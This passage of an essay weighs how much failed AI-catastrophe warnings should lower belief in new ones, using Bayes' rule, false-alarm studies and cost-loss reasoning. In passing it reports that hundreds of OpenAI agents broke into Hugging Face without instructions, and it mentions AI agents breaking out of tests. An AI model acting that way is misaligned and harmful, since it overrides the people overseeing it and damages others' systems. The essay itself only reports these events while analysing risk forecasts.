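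Two of Marcus's own claims from 2025 soon became out of date. He wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models act without human help, and that he saw no evidence that they could outcompete scientists and technologists except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over several days without instructions to do so. He also predicted that developers wouldn't fully solve a long list of problems within three years, including invented facts, weak reasoning and illegal chess moves. That forecast is open until 2028, and he has a good chance of being right because a single unsolved problem would be enough. But AI could become dangerous even if some of those problems remain.

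Marcus and Mock make a better case about the effects of the warnings. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes the opening of Mock's essay, which compares Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, to a six-year-old who has watched nothing but McDonald's commercials. Mock's point is that Hegseth had heard for years that AI would decide the fate of the world, so he naturally wanted it. Marcus says Hegseth turned to OpenAI when Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and for drones that kill without human control. If they are right, the warnings did harm, but that doesn't make the warnings false. Marcus himself doesn't think the danger is imaginary. He wants much more work on AI safety, says even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot", and fears that people who have heard too many false alarms will ignore the real one.

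### Errors about timing, capability and harm

Some of the failed forecasts that people cite against one another gave the wrong date, some misjudged what a technology would be able to do, and some were right about the technology but wrong about what people would do with it.

| Forecast | What went wrong | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky on nanotechnology, 1999 | Timing | Whether it would be deadly if it arrived |
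| Yudkowsky on his team's AI, 2001 | Timing, and who would make progress | Whether AI smarter than people would be dangerous |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Harm; it found little misuse | How people will misuse better models |
| Election deepfakes, 2024 | Harm; the fakes were cheap but didn't swamp the elections | Whether fakes do more damage elsewhere, such as in fraud |
| Superforecasters on AI tests, 2022 | Capability; they expected too little | Whether AI will cause extinction |
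| Zitron on language models, 2024 | Capability; he expected too little | Whether AI companies will ever earn enough to cover their costs |
| Ehrlich on famine, 1970 | Harm; the deaths didn't happen | Very little |

A person's past errors are most informative about their later claims of the same kind. If someone has twice expected a technology ten years too soon, their next date is probably too early as well, but that is a poor reason to think the technology will be harmless when it comes. Ehrlich's record damages his credibility more, because he was wrong about the harm itself and kept predicting it. Luu notes that Ehrlich published *The Population Explosion* in 1990 and said in 2015 that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

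Sometimes a failed forecast does weaken another, because the forecaster's argument connects them. Garfinkel thinks the early case for AI extinction risk relied on a rapid takeoff. If progress turns out to be gradual, people will have more chances to notice and fix mistakes, so the estimate of harm should fall. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders deny that the case ever needed a sudden leap. They think humanity would be in nearly as much trouble if AI took four years to far surpass human intelligence as if it took a week. Whether the failed forecast about a basement team should reduce fear of extinction depends largely on who is right.

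The same applies to sceptics. Someone who thought AI was safe because language models had stopped improving has lost that reason. Krishnan's reason is that engineers fix faults as they build. This doesn't depend on AI being weak, so Zitron's mistakes don't count against it.

Overconfidence is the fault most likely to carry over from one kind of claim to another. A person who has been nearly certain and wrong about nanotechnology, computing power or Google's user numbers probably isn't much better at judging when to be nearly certain about extinction. Listeners should move that person's next estimate, whether 99% or 0.01%, towards what other informed people think. Even if this lowered Yudkowsky's near-certainty to Garfinkel's few percent, the remaining risk would be large enough for most governments to treat as an emergency in any other field.

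### Warnings as advertising

Other critics focus on the warners' commercial interests more than their records. Ioan Marc Jones and Paris Marx argue that AI companies benefit from talk of catastrophe. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, so warning about it can impress investors and governments. It may also draw attention away from more ordinary complaints. According to West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport suggested that Anthropic deserved a Nobel Prize in marketing.

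The charge of self-interest explains well why companies often present danger and promise together. In its 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, for example, Anthropic described AI that might come to design its own successors and also hoped that this would bring "enormous good". The charge also explains how the heads of three leading companies could sign a statement about extinction in 2023 and carry on building AI. But someone who believes that a rival will build dangerous AI anyway might sincerely want to build it first and more carefully.

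Commercial motive explains much less about warnings from people with nothing to sell. Omohundro and Bostrom gave theirs years before companies sold chatbot subscriptions. Hinton no longer works for Google, and Stuart Russell is a professor. Coxon resigned from Anthropic before he gave his warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why that warning spread so widely when so many others hadn't. Marcus accuses AI companies of hype but still wants them to take safety more seriously. Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed about extinction don't run AI companies.

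People who warn about AI may have other interests. Authors sell books, campaigners need donations, and someone who resigns in public may enjoy the attention. Even Yudkowsky once had a project to promote, since his institute was trying to build AI in 2001. But sceptics want an audience too. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski as saying that the surest way to win a large following is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt". That rewards both those who say AI will certainly kill everyone and those who say it is all a scam.

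Someone with a motive to make a claim might make it whether or not it is true, so their word is weaker evidence, but the claim may still be true. For example, an advertiser's claim that a car is fast is weak evidence, but the car may still be fast, and anyone who wants to know can time it.

The marketing charge is also hard to combine with the argument from failed warnings. If companies warned of catastrophe only to advertise, they weren't sincerely forecasting, so the lack of a catastrophe isn't evidence of how well they can forecast. A critic can call some warnings advertising and others honest mistakes, but can't call the same warning both.

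#### The interest in reassurance

Companies also have strong reasons to say that AI is safe. Hospitals and banks don't want to buy something dangerous, and frightened voters may demand strict laws. Investors such as Sarah Guo do better if people don't worry, and officials who want fast growth have a similar interest. Jones and Marx describe a commercial incentive to warn of danger, but the incentive to deny it is at least as familiar. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product killed people.

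An AI company can serve its interests by warning about future models while reassuring people about the ones it sells now. Hubinger's warning about the next decade and his reassurance about current models fit this pattern. But an honest person who thought later systems would be the dangerous ones would say the same things, so the pattern can't show whether commercial interests influenced what he said.

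Statements are more informative when the speaker loses something by making them. According to Marcus, Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI at the Pentagon because it insisted on limits. That is hard to explain if its warnings are marketing, although the dispute was about surveillance and drones, not extinction. OpenAI gave up a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but even that can work as publicity, because a model too risky to release sounds impressive. Outside testers could help settle such cases if companies gave them access to the model and let them publish any finding, including that the model was neither very dangerous nor very good.

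## How far a failed warning should lower belief in the next

Step 6 of the argument from failed warnings is that new warnings deserve less belief. This is usually true if the first five steps hold, meaning that somebody predicted a catastrophe, was plainly wrong, and is now giving the same kind of warning again. But a failed warning can remove most of a listener's belief or hardly any of it, depending mainly on how sure the warner was.

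### Updating on a quiet period

Bayes' rule, which goes back to the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change. Let H be the warner's claim and E what happened, in this case a quiet period. P(H) is a listener's credence in the claim beforehand, and P(H | E) is the credence they should have afterwards. We can write the probability that H and E are both true either as P(H) × P(E | H) or as P(E) × P(H | E), so these two must be equal. The same goes for "not H". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves:

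P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

A listener should multiply the odds they gave the claim before the quiet period by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the quiet period if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a listener gives 50% credence to a warner's claim that a catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening by a certain date, and 50% to the view that there is no risk. Imagine 100 worlds where the warner is right and 100 where there is no risk. The date passes without a catastrophe in 10 of the first group and all of the second. The warner is therefore right in 10 of the 110 worlds without a catastrophe, so the listener's credence in the claim should fall from 50% to about 9%. If the warner had instead claimed a 10% chance within ten years, 90 of the first group would have gone those ten years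 without a catastrophe, and credence should fall only to 90 out of 190, or about 47%.

| What the warner claimed | Chance of a quiet period if the claim is right | Credence afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% by a certain date | 10% | 9% |
| 50% by a certain date | 50% | 33% |
| 10% within ten years | 90% | 47% |
| 90% if somebody builds a certain system, which nobody does | 100% | 50% |

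The last row covers the reply that the dangerous systems had not yet been built. Sometimes nobody knows whether that is true. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a dangerous enough system already existed. A warning that such a system had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe in the period then implied only a 9% chance of one overall. If no catastrophe happened, belief in the warning should fall from 50% to about 48%.

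If the listener's alternative view is a 1% chance rather than the extreme "no risk at all", the answer barely changes, with the 47.4% in the third row becoming 47.6%. The starting credence matters more. Someone who gave the warner's claim only 5% to begin with should drop to about 0.5% after a 90% warning fails, but only to about 4.5% after a 10% warning fails.

These figures are credences in the warner's claim, not chances of a catastrophe. Someone who gives even odds to a warning of "10% within ten years" should put the chance of catastrophe in the first decade at 5%. If none occurs, they should put the chance in the next decade at about 4.7%, provided the danger stays the same. If AI becomes much more capable, the second decade could be more dangerous, even though the warner has lost a little credibility.

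### "90 percent right"

Mueller thinks people who give a 10% chance of extinction have found a way never to be wrong. If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, they "will be free to proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right". He contrasts them with Morgenthau, who said he did not believe anything could be done to prevent nuclear war, and whose credibility suffered as the years went by.

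Someone who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade would be mistaken to claim they were 90% right when none occurred. The 90% is the chance they gave of survival, not a measure of their accuracy. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. After a decade without a catastrophe, the person who said 10% scores 0.01, slightly worse than the sceptic who said 0% and scores a perfect 0.

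Mueller is right that a single claim of this kind is barely testable. It would take 21 decades without a disaster to lower credence in "10% per decade" from 50% to below 10%. A large set of such claims is much easier to test. If 20 independent claims each gave a 10% chance of some disaster, and all were right, we would expect about two disasters, and the chance of none would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. If none occurred, someone who began at even odds between "these warners are right" and "none of these risks is real" should lower their credence in the first to about 11%.

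Twenty claims count as 20 separate tests only if they concern separate dangers. If 20 researchers all give a 10% chance of extinction from AI by 2036, and extinction doesn't happen by then, that is one test of their estimate, which loses no more credibility than if one person had made it.

Part of Mueller's complaint still holds. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction can get as much attention as a flat prediction, but the forecaster risks far less embarrassment. Forecasters can partly make up for this by also forecasting smaller disasters, as the people in Tetlock's project do. Suppose a warner's view of AI implies a 50% chance that an AI accident will kill at least a thousand people by 2031, and a sceptic's view implies almost none. If no such accident happens, someone who started with equal credence in the two views should lower their credence in the warner's from 50% to about 33%, a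 much bigger drop than a quiet decade would justify on the extinction claim alone.

### What a poor record does to a warner's word

A warning can also be evidence, since an expert's worry might mean that something is wrong. Philip Ball complains in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that most coverage of Coxon and Hubinger assumed that the people who make AI must know best. Whether a warning from such people should make a listener more confident that the danger is real depends on how often they warn when there is danger and how often they warn when there is none, which is their false alarm rate.

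Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new technologies (5%) are seriously dangerous, and that a source warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the safe ones. It will give 45 correct warnings and 285 false ones. A warning from this source therefore raises the probability that a technology is dangerous from 5% to about 14% (45 in 330), even though most of its warnings are false.

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). The warnings are still very useful, because a one-in-four chance of a tornado is far higher than the chance on an ordinary afternoon. The share of warnings that turn out false is called the false alarm *ratio*. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm *rate*, which is the share of safe cases in which the source gave a warning. Calculating the rate therefore requires counting the safe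 cases in which the source gave no warning. Lists of failed warnings leave those cases out, so they can't show how informative a source is.

Now suppose the source warns about 90% of dangerous technologies and 90% of safe ones. It gives 45 correct warnings and 855 false ones, so 5% of its warnings are correct, the same as the listener's prior (their credence before hearing the warning). Such a warning is useless, but it shouldn't lower the listener's credence. A warning should push credence below 5% only if the source warns about a larger share of safe technologies than of dangerous ones.

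In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers were right to disregard the boy's shouts, but they mistakenly acted as if the shouts meant there was no wolf. They should have gone back to watching the flock as carefully as if they had never hired him.

A listener who went from 5% to 14% after trusting the first source will return to 5% on learning that the source warns about nearly everything. This only undoes the earlier rise, though the fall is large enough to feel like evidence of safety. A sceptic who wants to bring the listener down to 0.1% needs another reason, such as Pinker's argument that intelligence can't be scaled up without limit.

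A careful source's silence is also evidence. If the source that warns against 90% of dangerous technologies and 30% of safe ones stays quiet about a new one, the chance of danger falls from 5% to about 0.7%. Silence from a source that hardly ever warns would lower it much less. Reassurance works the same way. If a company calls 95% of its safe products safe, but also 90% of its dangerous ones, its assurance should lower a listener's estimate of the chance of danger only from 5% to about 4.7%.

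### Several failures with one cause

In practice nobody hands us a warner's success rate, so we have to estimate it from their record. Suppose a listener knows nothing about a warner and treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what the listener should then expect. After *s* successes in *n* independent forecasts, the expected success rate is:

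(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the first warning from someone with no record has a one-half chance of being right. After five misses, the chance for the next warning is 1/7, or about 14%. A warner with a success rate of *r* would miss five times in a row with probability (1 − *r*)^5, so five misses make low rates far more plausible than high ones. Weighting each rate by this probability gives an average of 1/7.

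The formula assumes that the five forecasts could have failed separately. But anyone who used the same inflated estimates of Y2K chip failures to predict trouble with power, water, lifts, telephones and factories got all five forecasts wrong because of one mistake. The five should count as roughly one miss, which gives an expected success rate of about 1/3.

Most real records fall between these extremes. Five forecasts with a lot in common might be worth two independent ones, which gives an expected rate of 1/4. One way to judge how much forecasts overlap is to ask whether the success of one would have made the others much more likely to succeed. If so, their failures overlap too. This weakens the case of sceptics who count every repetition of an old warning as a separate failure, and of warners who blame five quite separate mistakes on bad luck with timing.

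The uniform prior also assumes that half of all warnings come true, which few people believe about warnings of catastrophe. In a similar calculation that starts with an expected success rate of one in 20, five independent failures lower it only to one in 25, so people who already expect most warnings to fail learn little from another failure.

A forecaster's explanation of a past error can help show which later claims share it. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he now says that he overlooked the demand for more scans once they got cheaper, and that he based his idea of the job on one former student. The first mistake could easily affect his other forecasts about jobs, but it has little to do with whether people could control a superintelligence.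 The second might affect a wider range of forecasts, since anyone can generalise too quickly from one example.

Agreement between warners, like repeated failure, is weaker evidence when the cases are not independent. Suppose five sources each warn about 90% of real dangers and 30% of safe technologies, and all five warn about the same technology. If they reached their views independently, a listener who initially gave the danger a 5% chance of being real should raise that to about 93%. If four of them are repeating the first, the listener should raise it only to about 14%. AI researchers who fear extinction have often read the same books and worked at the same few companies, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent researchers. The same is true of sceptics who all rely on one argument.

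Combining opinions can still help when people make different mistakes. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. But a median can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and most participants underestimated AI.

### Arguments that listeners can check

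A warner's track record matters most when listeners have only the warner's word to go on. Someone who has checked every step of a geometry proof can ignore who wrote it, even if the writer is a known liar. A Y2K warning about a single factory could be checked almost as directly, because the owner could set the clocks forward and see whether anything failed.

Few arguments about AI catastrophe are easy to check, so a reader who finds no mistake may have missed one. Suppose a specialist and an ordinary reader both start with 5% credence that an argument is sound. The specialist would find no flaw in 95% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones, so finding none should raise their credence to 50%. The ordinary reader would also find no flaw in 95% of sound arguments, but might find none in 40% of unsound ones, because they don't know where to look for the mistakes. Finding no flaw should therefore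 raise their credence only to about 11%. If the author has a history of persuasive arguments that turned out wrong, the ordinary reader has a good reason to start below 5%.

The author's track record also remains important when readers can't see all the evidence. METR's November findings about Anthropic depended partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR. The record also matters when the probability attached to a scenario comes from the author's judgement. Readers can check whether a self-improving AI is possible in principle, but they can't check in the same way whether 10% is a better estimate than 1%, so a history of overconfidence is directly relevant to that estimate.

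An argument can also mislead when every step is correct, because the author may have left out a point that would have changed the reader's mind. Someone who checks every step but reads only one side is still relying on the author's fairness. The best remedy is to read a capable opponent, who has a reason to find the omission.

### Belief and action

Listeners also have to decide what to do, and a lower credence doesn't always change that. A simple rule for such decisions compares the cost of a precaution, C, with the loss it would prevent, L. If *p* is the probability of the harm, doing nothing costs p × L on average, while the precaution costs C whatever happens. So it makes sense to act when p × L is greater than C, or:

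p > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule, which assumes that the precaution works completely. If it would prevent only half of the loss, the probability of the loss has to be twice as high to justify the precaution.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which students played the manager of a road company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. When a computerised aid followed this policy exactly, 64% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. A high share of a good adviser's warnings will therefore be false alarms when the possible loss is much bigger than the cost of the precaution.

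The same rule can distinguish between two proposals about AI. Suppose a new model might cause $1 trillion of damage. A programme of safety tests costs $1 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance of damage is above 0.1%. Delaying the model for a year costs $100 billion, so it is worthwhile only above 10%. The listener who went up to 14% because of a trusted source, then dropped back to 5% on finding the source useless, should go from supporting the delay to opposing it. The tests are worthwhile at either probability, even if they would catch only a tenth of the danger, since that raises the required probability to 1%.

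Someone who thinks the warnings have a terrible record may still want light precautions, but justifying a very burdensome one takes a fairly high credence in catastrophe. Rohit Krishnan claims that engineers fix faults as they build. If they would catch most of the danger anyway, a precaution prevents a smaller loss.

Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, applied the rule to volcanoes. They estimated how much people would have saved by acting on alerts from a computer model that uses earthquake signals. For Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimated that acting on the alerts would have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms, because closing the trails to the summit does little harm compared with the deaths of dozens of hikers. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where 22 people died in 2019, the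 estimated saving was more than 30%.

These are reconstructions after the event. The Ontake result covers a single eruption and assumes that people would have obeyed the fortieth alert as readily as the first. Ardid and colleagues recommend more cautious alerts only if officials can keep the public's trust. Their work on Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, also shows how a quiet record can mislead people about the value of precautions. Ruapehu had two small eruptions in the period they studied and nobody was hurt, so precautions over that period would have cost more than they saved. But skiers and hikers regularly visit the mountain, and the same eruptions could have been deadly on a busy day.

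#### Very small probabilities

The cost-loss rule gives strange answers when the loss is enormous. Ardid and colleagues cite an American benchmark of $12.5 million for each life. At that value, the extinction of eight billion people would be a loss of $100 quadrillion. The $100 billion delay would then be worthwhile if it removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. A listener could lower their credence from 10% to 0.01% because of failed warnings and still have to support the delay. The same reasoning could justify almost any expense to prevent almost any invented danger, as long as the imagined loss was large enough.

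This resembles Pascal's wager, the 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Many people think such reasoning has gone wrong when a tiny probability determines the conclusion, but they disagree about why. Scott Alexander admits on Astral Codex Ten that "nobody has a good theory of where the tails begin", meaning how small a probability has to be before the reasoning goes wrong.

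Two practical replies answer many arguments for taking precautions against a tiny chance of catastrophe. First, people can't estimate such small probabilities well enough for the calculation to mean much, since nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance. Second, the precaution may also carry a tiny chance of an equally terrible outcome. Delaying AI could delay a vaccine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic, or let a more reckless developer get ahead. The calculation has to include these risks too, and it is often unclear whether they are larger than the risks of going without the precaution.

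Neither reply helps much against the best-known AI warnings, because those give probabilities of at least several percent, and people buy fire insurance against much smaller chances. The objection matters if a sceptic brings the estimate down to almost nothing and a warner answers that the stakes still justify the same precautions. That answer makes the warner's own evidence irrelevant, so the warner should say how low the probability would have to be to change their mind.

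### How people respond to false alarms

People don't necessarily respond to failed warnings as Bayes' rule recommends. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that, after adjusting for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is what we would expect if people stop taking shelter after too many false alarms, but Simmons and Sutter did not directly measure how people responded to the warnings.

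For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done in response. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but they didn't believe that false alarms were more common where they lived. False alarms seem unlikely to make people complacent without their noticing, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues also note that most earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, had found no cry-wolf effect.

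Lim and colleagues then found no sign of the effect in surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. On average, participants thought about 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the actual rate in their counties was nearly 90%. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who take shelter more often also notice more often that no tornado came. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, though what people say in a survey may not match what they do during a real warning.

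LeClerc and Joslyn had more control in the road-salting experiment, because they could change the aid's advice while keeping the weather the same. The aid recommended salt at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of frost, depending on the group. People made worse decisions at the 10% setting, which produced many false alarms, than at a moderate one. Their decisions were also worse at 40%, which produced the fewest false alarms but missed many freezing nights. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% cut the share of false alarms only from 64% to 60% and had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice. People made better decisions and were more willing to follow the recommendation when they were also told the probability of frost.

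Trust was a poor guide to the quality of the advice. On a six-point scale, people trusted the aid at least as much when it recommended action only once the chance of frost reached 40% (2.76) as when it followed the best policy (2.63). Always taking the advice would have left them with nothing under the 40% rule, compared with $15,000 under the best policy.

Consistent with that result, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study based on a similar game, found that a flat instruction to take the precaution worked less well than a probability, because false certainty makes the adviser more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Giving both an instruction and a probability worked nearly as well as the best of either. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that being open about mistakes can reduce scepticism, though it also reports that warnings about hazards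 with many false alarms become less effective at prompting early action over time.

We should be careful about applying these results to AI. An official agency issues tornado warnings under fixed rules, and each one comes true or fails within about an hour. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another, and some won't be settled for decades. Still, the experiments give people who warn about AI a practical reason to state a modest probability openly. Someone who announces certain doom may persuade more people today, but will probably find it harder to persuade them again. Sceptics would be unfair to call every such probability an evasion, since stating probabilities helped people in these experiments make better decisions.

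### When a record should count heavily

A record of failed warnings should greatly reduce belief in a new one when most of these conditions hold:

- The earlier warnings gave a high probability and a date, and the date has passed.
- They failed for separate reasons.
- The new warning comes from the same people or depends on the same reasoning.
- Listeners can't check the case for themselves and have to trust the warner.

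If the first condition isn't met, the others matter much less, because there is hardly any failure to learn from. These conditions would count against a warning that deepfakes will swamp the next election, because it repeats a prediction that has already failed.

Coxon gave no probability when he warned about the end of the decade, and the decade isn't over. The failed predictions of famine and war that his critics cite came from other people and share little with his warning except alarm, so they should hardly lower belief in his.

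The fourth condition does apply to Coxon, because outsiders can't observe what people at Anthropic and OpenAI say to one another. Marcus usefully divides Coxon's statements into those he is in a position to make and those that are speculative or outside his expertise. Coxon's report of what his colleagues think should be judged by how accurately he has described people in the past, which his critics' examples don't address. His warning is mostly second-hand evidence of the danger itself. A listener who has already considered what AI researchers believe should raise their credence in the danger only a little on hearing that Coxon's colleagues share those beliefs.

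Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is his own estimate and runs to 2036. It also fails the first condition. If the decade passes quietly, a listener who began at even odds between "10%" and "no risk" should still give "10%" about a 47% chance of having been right, and the failed predictions of Ehrlich or Morgenthau shouldn't lower that much further. But listeners can't check how Hubinger arrived at 10%, and they have no set of his past forecasts to score, so they have good reason to treat his number as very uncertain in both directions. They would have something better to judge if he published yearly forecasts of smaller events, such as how often AI agents will break out of tests.
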